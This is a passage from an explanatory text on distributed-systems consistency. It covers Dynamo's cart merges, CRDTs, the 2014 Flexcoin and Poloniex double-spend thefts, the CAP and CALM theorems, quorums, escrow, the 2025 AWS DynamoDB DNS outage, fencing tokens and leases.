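Amazon used this method on a very large scale in Dynamo, the storage system behind its shopping carts. Amazon engineers DeCandia, Hastorun and colleagues describe the system in a paper reproduced in All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007). Dynamo is a different technology from DynamoDB, the database that Amazon sells to other companies (Scott Logic, *deconstructing dynamo*, 2020).

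Amazon wanted customers to be able to change their carts even if "data centers are being destroyed by tornados". To keep all copies identical, it would have had to refuse some changes whenever servers lost contact with each other. Dynamo therefore accepts every change it can store somewhere. If a server can't reach the latest version of a cart, it applies the customer's change to an older one.

Dynamo usually keeps three copies of each cart, and each version has a version vector, called a vector clock in the Dynamo paper. The vector's counters belong to the servers that handle the changes, so the number of counters does not depend on the number of customers. When the cart service reads a cart, Dynamo discards any version that another one replaces. If several concurrent versions remain, Dynamo returns all of them, and the cart service merges them and writes back the result.

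Suppose a cart contains a book and a lamp. The customer removes the lamp on a phone, and one server stores a cart with only the book. The customer then adds a kettle on a laptop, but the server handling that request cannot reach the new version. It adds the kettle to the old version and stores a cart with all three items. The vectors correctly show that the two stored versions are concurrent. The cart service then merges them by keeping every item from both, which puts the lamp back in the cart.

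The merge fails for the same reason that Daisy's entry returned. The lamp is in one version of the cart but not the other, either because the customer added it to the first or because they removed it from the second. A plain union always treats the difference as an addition. LOCUS avoided this in its file directories by taking the union and then removing any entries that users had deleted, but that requires a record of deletions, much like a death certificate.

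Dynamo's merge never loses an addition, a preference that makes commercial sense for Amazon. The blog post *Dynamo* (2026) notes that a stale cart is fine while an unavailable one loses money. A customer who sees an unwanted lamp at the checkout can remove it again, but one whose kettle has vanished may not notice, and Amazon loses the sale.

DeCandia and colleagues counted how many versions the cart service received for each request over 24 hours:

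| Versions returned | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.94% |
| 2 | 0.00057% |
| 3 | 0.00047% |
| 4 | 0.00009% |

The last three rows add up to 0.00113%, or about 113 in every ten million requests. However, all four rows add up to about 99.94%, and the paper does not explain the remaining 0.06%. Even if all of those requests returned several versions, the total would be about one request in 1,700. The paper attributes the increases in concurrent versions mainly to many writers, usually automated programs, changing the same cart at once, and not to failures.

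These numbers show that the cart service rarely had to merge versions of a cart. They don't measure how often customers saw an old cart, because a read that finds a single outdated version is counted in the first row. They also don't measure how often a removed item came back, since many merges would have involved only additions.

Dynamo also has a shortcut that could cause unnecessary merges. A cart's vector grows as more servers handle changes to the cart, so when it reaches a limit of about ten counters, Dynamo drops the least recently updated one. Suppose an old version has a count of 1 for server X, and a newer version based on it has lost its counter for X. The old version now has the higher count for X, so the two look concurrent and the cart service merges them, restoring anything the customer has since removed. DeCandia and colleagues acknowledge that dropping counters makes it harder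 to tell which version came from which, but they had not investigated this thoroughly because it had caused no problems in production.

### Last-writer-wins and fixed merging rules

Developers who do not want to write their own merging code can use Dynamo's last-writer-wins option, which keeps the version with the latest timestamp and discards the rest. Amazon used it for information about customers' sessions on the site.

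For a cart, the result would depend on which server's clock was ahead. If the phone's version had the later timestamp, the cart would contain only the book, without the kettle the customer had added. If the laptop's version had the later one, the cart would contain the book, the kettle and the lamp the customer had removed. In either case, one of the customer's two changes would disappear without any message, leaving no trace of a conflict to investigate. That may be tolerable for session data, but it is dangerous for an entry that records casualties.

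Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) build the merging rules into the data itself. Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, proposed them because they found existing methods for eventual consistency "ad-hoc and error-prone". A later article of the same title by Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro (2018) gives two defining properties. Any agent can change its copy without coordinating with the others, and any two agents that have received the same updates end up in the same state, even if the updates arrived in a different order.

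The simplest example is a set that only allows additions and merges by union. A set that also allows removals needs more bookkeeping. In a common design, the observed-remove set, every addition gets a unique tag, and a removal cancels only the tags that the agent making it has seen. The customer's phone would cancel the lamp's tag. The laptop's version still contains the lamp, but the merge applies the cancellation there too, so the cart contains the book and the kettle. If the laptop had added a second lamp in the meantime, that lamp would have a new tag and would stay.

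This would have stopped the lamp from coming back, but basic versions of the design have to store the cancelled tags. The agents then have to decide when they can safely delete them, as Xerox's servers did with death certificates.

A fixed rule makes the copies agree, but it can still discard information. Last-writer-wins is itself a CRDT. *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types* (2011), a longer report by Shapiro's group, defines it in a passage that Guindon quotes. The timestamp in that definition can be a counter combined with the machine's identifier, so the "last" of two concurrent updates may be the one from the machine with the higher identifier.

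A system can also merge numbers by a fixed rule. Parker and colleagues suggest recording how much each half of a split network has added to or taken from an account, then applying all the changes to the original balance. In their example of the $20 million account, this gives minus $20 million. The sum is correct and every copy will agree on it, but the bank may have wanted to refuse one of the withdrawals. They suggest limiting withdrawals while the network is split, which gives up some availability.

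### The order of writing and the order of seeing

A version vector records which updates a version includes. It tracks the order in which reports were written, which can differ from the order in which agents made their observations. Suppose drone C photographs the rubble at nine but is out of contact until half past ten. It then receives B's report of "clear", with the vector 1, 1, 0, and immediately writes up its own nine o'clock sighting. Its new version has the vector 1, 1, 1, so "blocked" replaces "clear" on every drone that receives it, even though "blocked" rests on older evidence. The vector correctly shows that C had B's report, but not whether C's software used it. Adding the time of each observation to the report would help, but the drones would then depend on their clocks again.

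The vector also cannot show that an observation was correct, or that the road has not changed since. If B had been looking at the wrong street, its "clear" would still have replaced "blocked". The method assumes that agents increase only their own counters, but a lying peer can break that rule.

These gaps are tolerable in a shopping cart because the customer looks at it before paying. Parker and colleagues warn that reconciliation is impossible once a system has taken an outside action that it can neither undo nor compensate for. The drones can merge their reports about the road at any time, but if an ambulance has already driven down it, the merged report comes too late to change the route.

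## Two bitcoin exchanges in 2014: withdrawals against an old balance

A payment is also an outside action that a later merge cannot undo. In early March 2014, attackers took bitcoins from Flexcoin and Poloniex by sending many requests at once. The software approved each request against a balance that did not yet show the others.

Bitcoin runs on a peer-to-peer network, but these thefts exploited the companies' own account records. Both companies were central services, with no gossip between independent agents. The thefts show the harm from acting on old state unusually clearly, because the number of bitcoins stolen measures it.

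### What the companies reported

Flexcoin, based in Alberta, Canada, described itself as the "world's first bitcoin bank", according to CIO's *Withdrawal vulnerabilities enabled bitcoin theft from Flexcoin Poloniex*. It held some customers' coins offline and the rest in a "hot wallet" connected to the internet. On 2 March an attacker stole all 896 bitcoins in the hot wallet, which DW's *Flexcoin falls to hacker heist* (2014) valued at about $600,000.

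Flexcoin attributed the theft to a flaw in the code that handled transfers between customers, in a statement quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Bitcoin bank Flexcoin shuts down after attackers loot 570000 from hot wallet* (2014). The attacker sent thousands of simultaneous requests to move coins from one account to another, overdrawing the sending account "before balances were updated". The attacker then repeated this through more accounts.

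Suppose an attacker starts with one bitcoin and gets ten transfers of it approved before the balance changes. The receiving account now shows ten bitcoins. Ten simultaneous transfers of that balance give the next account 100, and a third round gives 1,000, which is more than Flexcoin's hot wallet held.

Flexcoin could not cover the loss and closed immediately. The attacker could not reach the coins in offline storage. International Business Times' *Bitcoin in Fresh Crisis as $600,000 Hack Forces Flexcoin Bank Closure* reports that the company would return those coins to customers free of charge.

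Poloniex, an exchange in the United States, lost 12.3% of its bitcoins. An Ars Technica report, reposted on Webroot Community, puts the loss at 76.69 bitcoins, or just under $50,000, so the exchange must have held about 620. Its owner explained on a bitcoin forum that when several withdrawals were placed together, the site processed them at more or less the same time. According to SC Media's *Bitcoin exchange, Poloniex, loses 12.3 percent of funds*, this left accounts with negative balances, which the site's security features did not "explicitly" check for. Finance Magnates' *Poloniex Hacked, Bitcoins Stolen and Trading Halted* reports that Poloniex blamed its own design, which should have processed withdrawals one after another. A separate check for unusual activity worked, and the site froze the accounts before it lost more.

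Poloniex survived and restored withdrawals in less than a day, according to CoinDesk's *Poloniex Loses 12.3% of its Bitcoins in Latest Bitcoin Exchange Hack*. It then put all requests into a single queue to process them in sequence, and planned to check for a negative balance before each payment. Customers bore the loss at first, but by July the exchange said it had repaid them all, according to *Poloniex Claims All Customers Repaid Following March Bitcoin Hack* (2014).

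### Was the database to blame?

In *NoSQL Meets Bitcoin and Brings Down Two Exchanges*, Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist then at Cornell University, blamed the type of database the exchanges used. NoSQL databases spread data over many machines and often give weaker guarantees about simultaneous changes than traditional databases do. The summary on Sirer's blog, Hacking Distributed, is that weak NoSQL systems let users make money out of thin air.

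A discussion on Hacker News sets out the kind of code at issue, which takes four steps:

1. Read the balance.
2. Subtract the amount requested.
3. Write the new balance.
4. Pay out the money.

If the program runs twice at the same time, both runs can read the old balance before either writes a new one. Traditional databases let a programmer lock the balance while reading it, so that the second run has to wait. The mistake is hard to avoid in a database without such locks, but a programmer can also forget to use them where they are available.

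Programmers seem more often to forget to group the steps into a transaction, a set of operations that the database treats as one. A paper quoted in the same discussion counted 22 flaws of this kind. Five came from a weak default setting in the database, and the other 17 came from missing transactions, which a stricter setting would not have fixed. The count covers other software, so it doesn't establish what happened at Flexcoin or Poloniex, but it makes the companies' own explanations plausible. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, writes on its blog that a wide variety of bugs had led to thefts from bitcoin services.

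### Two copies of one balance

The same thing can happen with correct code on each machine if there are two machines. Suppose servers A and B each hold a copy of an account with a balance of 100. Each receives a request to withdraw 80, finds that its copy covers the amount, and pays. The servers then exchange records and apply both changes:

100 − 80 − 80 = −60

Both copies now show minus 60. They have converged, as eventual consistency requires, but the bank has paid out 160 from an account that held 100.

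The records can also converge on a figure that hides the loss. Each server wrote a balance of 20, so under last-writer-wins both copies show 20 and pass a check for negative balances. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) call this a classic "lost update".

### The CAP theorem

The servers could avoid all this by consulting each other before every payment. The CAP theorem concerns what happens when they lose contact. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, defined the terms and proved it:

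- **Consistency** means that operations appear to happen one at a time, in a single order. A read that starts after a write has finished must return that write's value or a later one.
- **Availability** means that every request to a working server eventually gets a response.
- **Partition tolerance** means that the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The proof needs only two servers. Suppose A and B both hold a balance of 100, and the network loses every message between them. A customer withdraws 80 at A. Availability requires A to respond, so it completes the withdrawal and records a balance of 20. Somebody then asks B for the balance. B also has to respond, and it has received exactly the messages it would have received if nobody had withdrawn anything, so it answers 100. Consistency requires 20, so no program can provide all three guarantees.

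Gilbert and Lynch's result applies to two groups of servers, so adding more copies does not help if the network splits between the groups. The designer has to give up either accurate balances or uninterrupted withdrawals. If one server handles every change to an account and the others forward requests to it, the balance is always right, but customers cut off from that server cannot withdraw money. If every server keeps answering, customers can always withdraw, but the account can go to minus 60.

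Clocks help only a little. Without them, a server cannot distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so it can't guarantee correct answers even when every message is delivered. If servers have timers and every message arrives within a known time or not at all, a server can query the central one, wait long enough for a reply, and use its own latest value only if none comes. Gilbert and Lynch show that this gives consistent answers whenever no messages are lost. They also describe a version that resends updates until every server has acknowledged them, which limits how long stale values can last once the network recovers. Eventual consistency sets no such limit. But B can still approve the second withdrawal, because it falls back on its own latest value when no reply comes.

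### Why waiting costs time on a healthy network

Most of the time, a network has no partition, and Daniel Abadi of Yale University thought people overstated the CAP theorem's influence on database design. His paper *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design* (2012) argues that a trade-off between consistency and latency, the delay before a response, had influenced several well-known systems more directly. His acronym PACELC combines the two trade-offs. As Brooker (2014) quotes it, if there is a partition (P), the system trades availability against consistency (A and C), and else (E), it trades latency against consistency (L and C).

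To avoid approving a payment against an old balance, B must wait for a message from A, which takes time to arrive. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues used measured network delays to calculate how many transactions a second can change the same item when the servers must agree on each one. With two servers in one data centre, the limit is 1,125 a second. Between Virginia and Oregon, each agreement takes 83 milliseconds, which limits the rate to 12 a second. With eight Amazon sites around the world, the limit is slightly over two a second.

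These limits apply only to requests that compete for the same item. Two customers withdrawing from different accounts do not delay each other. Poloniex's single queue was stricter than necessary, since one queue per account would also have prevented overdrawing, but a small exchange could presumably tolerate the delay.

A shorter delay is enough to hurt a large company. *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) cites a finding that an extra 100 milliseconds cost Amazon 1% of its sales. A moving vehicle may have even less time.

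### Quorums

A system can wait for some of the copies instead of all of them. Suppose there are *N* copies of a balance. A write counts as done once *W* copies have acknowledged it, and a read returns the newest value among the first *R* copies to answer. These numbers are the write quorum and the read quorum. If

*R* + *W* > *N*,

every read includes at least one copy that has the latest completed write. The reason is simple counting. If the two groups had no copy in common, there would have to be at least *R* + *W* copies, which is more than exist. With three copies, setting both quorums to two is enough, because 2 + 2 > 3.

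Many operators choose smaller quorums for speed. Cassandra, a widely used database modelled on Amazon's Dynamo, had a default of three copies with *R* = *W* = 1 at the time. Suppose a write has reached one of the three copies, and a read picks a copy at random. Two of the three still have the old value, so the read misses the write with probability 2/3. The general formula divides the number of possible read quorums that avoid the written copies by the number of all possible read quorums:

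C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For *N* = 3 and *R* = *W* = 1 this gives 2/3. Waiting for a second copy to acknowledge the write reduces it to 1/3.

In practice the chance soon falls, because systems like Cassandra send every write to all the copies and merely stop waiting after the first *W* have answered. Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues estimated how quickly. They obtained figures on response times from two companies, LinkedIn and Yammer, and used them to simulate reads that start at various moments after a write. To test the simulator, they compared its predictions with a real Cassandra system on three servers, and the predicted chance of a fresh read was off by about 0.3 percentage points on average. Their results for three copies and *R* = *W* = 1 were:

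| Response times based on | Stale reads immediately after a write | Time until 99.9% of reads are fresh |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 2.6% | 1.85 ms |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 56.1% | 45.5 ms |
| Yammer | 10.7% | 1,364 ms |
| Copies on several continents | 67% | 113 ms |

In the last row, the chance of a stale read starts at the theoretical two-thirds, as expected when a write has reached only the nearest copy and the others are 75 milliseconds away. Yammer's chance starts much lower but takes over a second to fall to 0.1%, because a small share of its writes were very slow. Having reads wait for two copies would cut that time to 202 milliseconds. For the slowest one in a thousand requests, the combined read and write time would still be only about 43 milliseconds, compared with 230 for the fastest configuration that guarantees fresh reads.

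These results explain why operators accept small quorums for social networks, where a user who misses a colleague's post will see it a moment later. The results are less reassuring for a bank, because an attacker can choose when to read. Even with solid-state drives, someone who sent 1,000 requests immediately after a withdrawal would get about 26 answers based on the old balance.

Overlapping quorums would not have stopped the attack on their own either. They guarantee that a read finds every *completed* write. If two withdrawals read the balance before either writes a new one, both correctly find 100 and go ahead. The system must also make the second withdrawal wait, or reject it when its write arrives. If *W* is more than half of *N*, any two writes share at least one copy, and the node holding that copy can reject a change based on an outdated balance. The bank must then hold back the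 money until the write succeeds.

### Which rules survive without coordination

Waiting slows a system down, so it is useful to know when it is unnecessary. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues start from invariants, rules that must always hold, such as "the balance is never negative". Suppose two copies start from the same valid state, and each accepts only changes that keep its own state valid. If merging the results always gives another valid state, the changes are "invariant confluent", and the copies can accept them without consulting each other. They prove that this condition is also necessary. If it fails, no design can keep the rule, answer every request, bring the copies into agreement and avoid coordination all at once.

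Deposits pass the test, since adding money at two servers cannot push a balance below zero. Withdrawals fail it, as the two payments of 80 show. The answer always depends on the combination of rule and operation:

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| The balance is never negative | Deposit | Yes |
| The balance is never negative | Withdraw | No |
| No two employees share an ID | Take a particular ID | No |
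| No two employees share an ID | Take any unused ID from the server's own range | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
| At least one user remains | Delete a user | No |

The last row has the same structure as the drones' separate reservations of East Road and West Road.

A small change to a specification can remove the need to wait. For example, if two servers both try to give out ID 5, they have to agree on who gets it, but they never clash if one gives out odd numbers and the other even numbers.

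The researchers tested how much this matters in practice using TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier's orders and payments. Ten of its twelve rules needed no coordination. The other two required order numbers to run in sequence, and a redesign confined the numbering to a single server, where it took under 0.2% of the processing time. The resulting prototype handled 12.7 million orders a second on 200 servers, about 25 times the previous best.

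This method protects only the rules that developers write down. If a developer specifies that balances must not be negative but forgets that each customer has a daily limit, the analysis may approve operations that break the limit. The researchers recommend falling back on full coordination when the list of rules might be incomplete. If every read must be up to date, coordination is always necessary, however complete the list is.

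### The CALM theorem

Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program monotonic if extra information never forces it to withdraw a conclusion. If a set of inputs *S* is contained in a set *T*, then the output for *S* must be contained in the output for *T*. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", states that a program can be implemented consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the outcome does not depend on the order in which messages arrive, but individual reads may still be out of date.

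The first example is deadlock, in which program 1 waits for program 2 while program 2 waits for program 1. Servers can share their records of which programs are waiting for which, and any server that finds a circle can announce a deadlock immediately, because no later message will remove the circle. The second example is clearing unused memory. A server with no record of any reference to an object must still wait for messages from all the other servers before deleting it, because a message about a reference may still be on its way.

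For the rescue drones, "Has anyone seen a casualty in this street?" is a monotonic question, since one sighting settles it. Whether the street is free of casualties is non-monotonic, because the next message may report a sighting. Checking whether an account can cover a withdrawal is also non-monotonic. The account covers a payment of 80 only if nobody else has already withdrawn the money, and a server can't establish that from the messages it has.

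The theorem began as a conjecture in 2010. Ameloot and colleagues later proved it, but only for database queries in a particular model of a network. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, notes that developers invoked both this theorem and the CAP theorem much more broadly than their proofs allowed. The paper extends the result to any specification that pairs inputs with permitted outputs, and derives the CAP theorem from it.

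The paper also uses an election with three voters to explain what coordination is for. If the first two ballots are both for candidate *a*, an official can announce the winner immediately, because the third ballot cannot change the result. If they are split, the official can safely announce that nobody has a majority *yet*, but must close the polls to rule out a third ballot before announcing "no winner" as the final result. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment, and treats locks, queues and voting protocols as different ways to enforce one. Similarly, any drone can safely report "no casualties found so far", but the drones must agree that the search is over before any of them reports "no casualties".

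Some businesses prefer to risk a mistake and apologise if it happens. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of a shop that takes orders without checking stock and, if an item has sold out, sends the customer an email and a coupon. That works when mistakes are rare and cheap and the shop knows whom to contact. Poloniex did something similar by repaying its customers over four months, but it had lost only an eighth of its bitcoins. Flexcoin's loss was too large for it to compensate anyone.

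### Dividing the balance into allowances

A system can also coordinate in advance. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues describe a method called escrow, in which a bank divides a balance of $100 among five servers and lets each pay out up to $20 without contacting the others.

If two servers share a balance of 100, each gets an allowance of 50, which it may pay out even if it loses contact with the other. Together they can never pay out more than 100, so the balance cannot go negative. Withdrawals are still not invariant confluent in general, but the allowances replace the rule about the shared balance with two separate rules, one for each server to check alone.

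The cost is that neither server can approve a withdrawal of 80 on its own, although the account holds 100. To serve the request at A, the servers have to move part of B's allowance:

| Step | A's allowance | B's allowance | On its way | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B gives up 30 and sends it to A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| A receives it | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A pays 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

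If B now receives the other request for 80, it refuses. Every row adds up to 100 because B reduces its own allowance before it messages A. If B waited for A's confirmation first, both servers could briefly spend the same 30. But if the message gets lost, neither server can spend that 30 until B resends it, and A must then make sure not to count the 30 twice.

A transfer also needs a working connection, so during a partition a customer may be unable to withdraw money that is in the account. More servers make this worse. With five servers, a customer cut off from four can withdraw only 20. If a server fails, its share is unavailable until it recovers, and if customers favour one server, its allowance runs out while the other servers' allowances go unused.

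Each server must still manage its own allowance carefully. If A handles two simultaneous requests for 50 by reading its allowance twice before changing it, it pays out 100, which is Flexcoin's mistake on a smaller scale. Making one request wait for the other prevents this and adds little delay within a single machine. In one of the tests by Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, eight servers that used locks but did not have to agree with one another still handled about 1.1 million transactions a second. A server must also never restart from an old backup of its allowance. If A has spent its 50 and an operator restores last night's copy, A will spend the 50 again.

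Allowances work only for things that can be divided. Two rescue teams sharing ten stretchers can take five each, but if they share a single ambulance, one team has to hold the right to send it out and the other has to ask.

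## The AWS outage of October 2025: an out-of-date freshness check

The two exchanges lost money because their software read a balance correctly and acted on it too late. A similar delay made DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database, unreachable in Northern Virginia at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025. A program had correctly checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but other programs installed even newer lists before it installed its own. Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and the failures that followed lasted more than fourteen hours.

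### A planner and three enactors

Customers reach DynamoDB through a name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) turns into the address of one of several hundred load balancers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that keeps the DNS records current. One program, the planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. Three programs called enactors apply the plans by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. The enactors all do the same work but run in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

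Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An enactor installs a plan by building a complete new set of records beside the old ones, then changing a single pointer so that DynamoDB's name leads to the new set. Operators can undo a bad plan by pointing the name back to the old set. But old sets pile up, so after installing a plan, an enactor runs a clean-up that deletes plans many generations older.

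DynamoDB has several names, including separate ones for different versions of internet addressing, and an enactor updates them one at a time. Each name has a lock that stops two enactors from changing it at once. If the lock is taken, an enactor waits and tries again.

### How the address disappeared

The plan numbers here are invented ones from Howard's talk:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks, once, that it is newer than the plan in use. It is.
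2. A tries to lock one of the names, finds the lock taken, waits, and finds it taken again. This happens several times in a row, which is very unusual.
3. Meanwhile, the planner keeps writing plans and the other enactors keep installing them.
4. Enactor B installs plan 145 under every name and starts its clean-up.
5. A finally gets the lock on DynamoDB's main name and points the name to plan 110.
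6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so much older than plan 145.

DynamoDB's domain name now pointed to records that no longer existed, so a computer that asked for its address got a valid reply with no address in it.

The designers had expected that an older plan might sometimes replace a newer one, and accepted this because the system was eventually consistent and the next plan would soon correct it. That is reasonable as long as the older plan still works, but the clean-up deleted it. The clean-up used a plan's age as a sign that nothing pointed to it any more, much as Xerox's servers relied on no old entry returning after 30 days. It should have checked the pointer at the moment of deletion.

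The next plan should still have restored the address soon afterwards, but each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, in case an operator wanted to go back. If either change failed, neither took effect. The enactors' code could not handle a missing plan at this step, so every update failed until people intervened.

Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* calls this the actual bug and criticizes Howard's hour-long talk for spending only twelve seconds on it. Accidentally deleting the active plan by hand would have caused the same outage, without any race between enactors. The criticism is fair, since the race removed the address but the rollback code kept it missing for over two and a half hours.

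Surfing Complexity (2025) observes that every mechanism involved was meant to make the system more reliable: the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer.

### The services that failed in turn

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's name stops returning an address, and new connections fail |
| 0:38 | Engineers trace the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records |
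| 1:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
| 2:25 | Engineers restore the DNS records |
| 5:28 | Some customers can start new virtual servers again |
| 6:52 | Monitoring detects faulty health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 | Engineers turn off the automatic response to those checks |
| 13:50 | Virtual servers work normally |
| 14:20 | AWS's main period of disruption ends |

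The times in Amazon's running statement are slightly different. It puts the diagnosis at 0:26 and the return of all services to normal at 15:01. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, had to wait until 4:05 the next morning.

Hundreds of alarms went off in the DynamoDB team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it among the rest. Many of their recovery tools relied on the enactors, which had broken. DNS caches still held the empty answer after the records were restored, so some customers could not reconnect until 2:40.

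EC2, which rents out virtual servers, did not fully recover until 13:50. Its management software holds a lease, a permission that expires, on each physical machine and renews it by checking the machine every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases ran out across the region. Virtual servers that were already running continued to run, but EC2 would not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software had so many leases to renew that they expired again before it could finish. Engineers had no procedure for this, but from 4:14 they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the management software, which cleared the queues.

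New virtual servers then started faster than the network could receive their settings. Health checks failed on healthy machines, so load balancers repeatedly dropped them and took them back.

AWS's customer support site failed in a different way. It moved to another region as planned, and its designers had prepared for the account-data system to give no usable response. But that system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

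AWS turned off the planner and enactors worldwide, since the same race could have happened in any region. It had a tested fix by 22 October and had the automation running everywhere again by 28 October. It also promised:

- extra protection against incorrect DNS plans
- a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks
- tests of how EC2 recovers its leases
- better limits on incoming work when queues grow long.

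Howard added that most plans only adjusted capacity and could have waited hours. With fewer plans, the race would never have been discovered. AWS could send routine changes through a slow channel and emergencies through a fast one, but then nobody would know whether the rarely used fast channel still worked.

### A correct answer that went out of date

On the ARPANET, corrupted sequence numbers made old updates look new. In the AWS outage, the plan numbers and the comparison were correct, but A relied on the result after it had stopped being true.

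*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) used a program that tries every possible order of events to reproduce the race. The program found an order in which a fast enactor installs plan 4, a slow one replaces it with plan 3, and the fast one's clean-up deletes plan 3. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (Demirbas, 2025) adapted the model and found that the race appeared when an enactor received, installed and cleaned up plans in separate steps, but not when it did all three in one uninterrupted step. Both models are simplified and rest partly on guesses about AWS's software.

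AWS built its own model after the outage. According to Howard, the original design was correct, and small changes over the years had introduced the fault. A model made at the start would therefore have missed it. Engineers used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the new model with the code running on the day of the outage. Amazon Q found the important differences, along with some that were only simplifications in the model.

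### Comparing at the moment of writing

Checking again just before writing would have made the race much less likely, but there would still be a gap between the check and the write. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, points out that a program can pause at any moment, including during that gap. Some programming languages occasionally stop a program for minutes to free unused memory. A request can also be delayed after the program sends it; GitHub once had network messages delayed by about 90 seconds.

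The storage system can close the gap by comparing and writing in a single step. A's request becomes "install plan 110 if the plan in use is older than 110". Storage already has plan 145, so it refuses, however long the request took to arrive. This method does not use clocks, but the storage must handle competing writes one at a time, and if it has several copies, they must coordinate.

In a common variant, the request includes the value A expects to replace, as in "replace plan 109 with plan 110". Storage would reject this too, because the plan in use is 145. But if A's software then looked up the current plan and retried with "replace plan 145 with plan 110", the request would succeed. So the programmer has to make A compare the plan numbers again before each attempt.

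The enactors already used this method for their locks. A lock was a DNS record containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Every update began by deleting that record, specifying the exact contents the enactor expected, and then creating it again. If another enactor had taken the lock, the deletion failed and Route 53 rejected the whole update. This check worked correctly throughout the outage, but it only proved that A held the lock, which it did when it installed plan 110.

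### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann recommends fencing tokens, which are increasing numbers that a lock service issues with each lock. A program attaches its token to every write. Storage records the highest token it has received and rejects any write with a lower one. In Kleppmann's example, one program gets token 33 and pauses until its lock expires. A second program gets token 34 and writes. When the first program resumes and tries to write with token 33, storage rejects the write.

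Whether this would have helped AWS depends on what the token numbers. Suppose storage enforced one of two rules:

| Write | Lock token | Plan | Rule: refuse lower lock tokens | Rule: refuse lower plan numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B installs its plan | 34 | 145 | Accepts | Accepts |
| A's delayed write arrives from an earlier, expired lock | 33 | 110 | Refuses | Refuses |
| A takes the lock again and writes | 35 | 110 | Accepts | Refuses |

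The last row matches what happened in October. A was delayed while waiting for the lock, so it would have received the newest token and used it to install an old plan. Numbering the plans would have worked, because the plan itself had to be up to date.

Fencing doesn't depend on clocks either, but storage has to check the tokens and something has to issue them in increasing order. Kleppmann thinks issuing them probably requires several machines to agree on each number, because a counter on one machine is lost if that machine fails. In *Leader Election*, a talk on the theory and practice of fencing, Medworth (2025) gives the example of a serious outage at a Google service whose operators thought they were doing everything right.

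Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, a locking method invented by antirez, who replied the next day. antirez (2016) argues that if storage can enforce tokens, it can settle races without a strong lock. That seems right for DynamoDB, where Howard says the lock was there mainly to make the system easier to reason about. antirez also objects that people often need locks for things that cannot check a token, such as an outside service or a physical object being moved. An ambulance is a good example, since nothing on the road checks whether its map is current.

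### Leases

A lease can keep the result of a check valid for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy for ten seconds without checking whether the file has changed, because the server will not allow changes without that computer's approval. If the computer is unreachable, the change waits until the lease expires. Gray and Cheriton calculated that for files used by a single computer, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies current by 90%.

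The holder must stop relying on the lease slightly before the server considers it expired. If the server grants a term *t*ₛ, the holder can safely use

*t*꜀ = *t*ₛ − (*m*ₚ + 2*m*ᵣ) − ε,

or zero if that is negative. Here *m*ₚ is the time the message takes to travel, *m*ᵣ is the time each computer takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for clock error. If the message takes 0.1 seconds in total and the allowance is another 0.1 seconds, a ten-second lease is good for 9.8 seconds.

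Like the age fields in routing updates, leases only need clocks to run at nearly the same speed. *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?*, by an engineer at MongoDB, estimates that two servers' timers could drift apart by at most about 0.21%, or 11 milliseconds over a five-second lease. Resetting a clock is more dangerous. Kleppmann noted that Redis, the database Redlock was designed for, used a clock that could jump when reset, and antirez agreed to change it.

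Pauses are harder to handle. A program can check that its lease is valid, pause until the lease expires, and then write. Storage that does not check tokens will accept the write.

AWS's locks were already leases, since each had an expiry time. To prevent the race, one lease would have had to cover A's whole job, from its check to its last update. AWS had decided against locks covering several names because they would have made the system more complex. Such a lease would also have made B wait for A, even if B had an urgent plan. Repeating the check after taking each lock would be simpler and would leave only the risk of a pause long enough for the lock to expire.

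### Independent enactors, one planner

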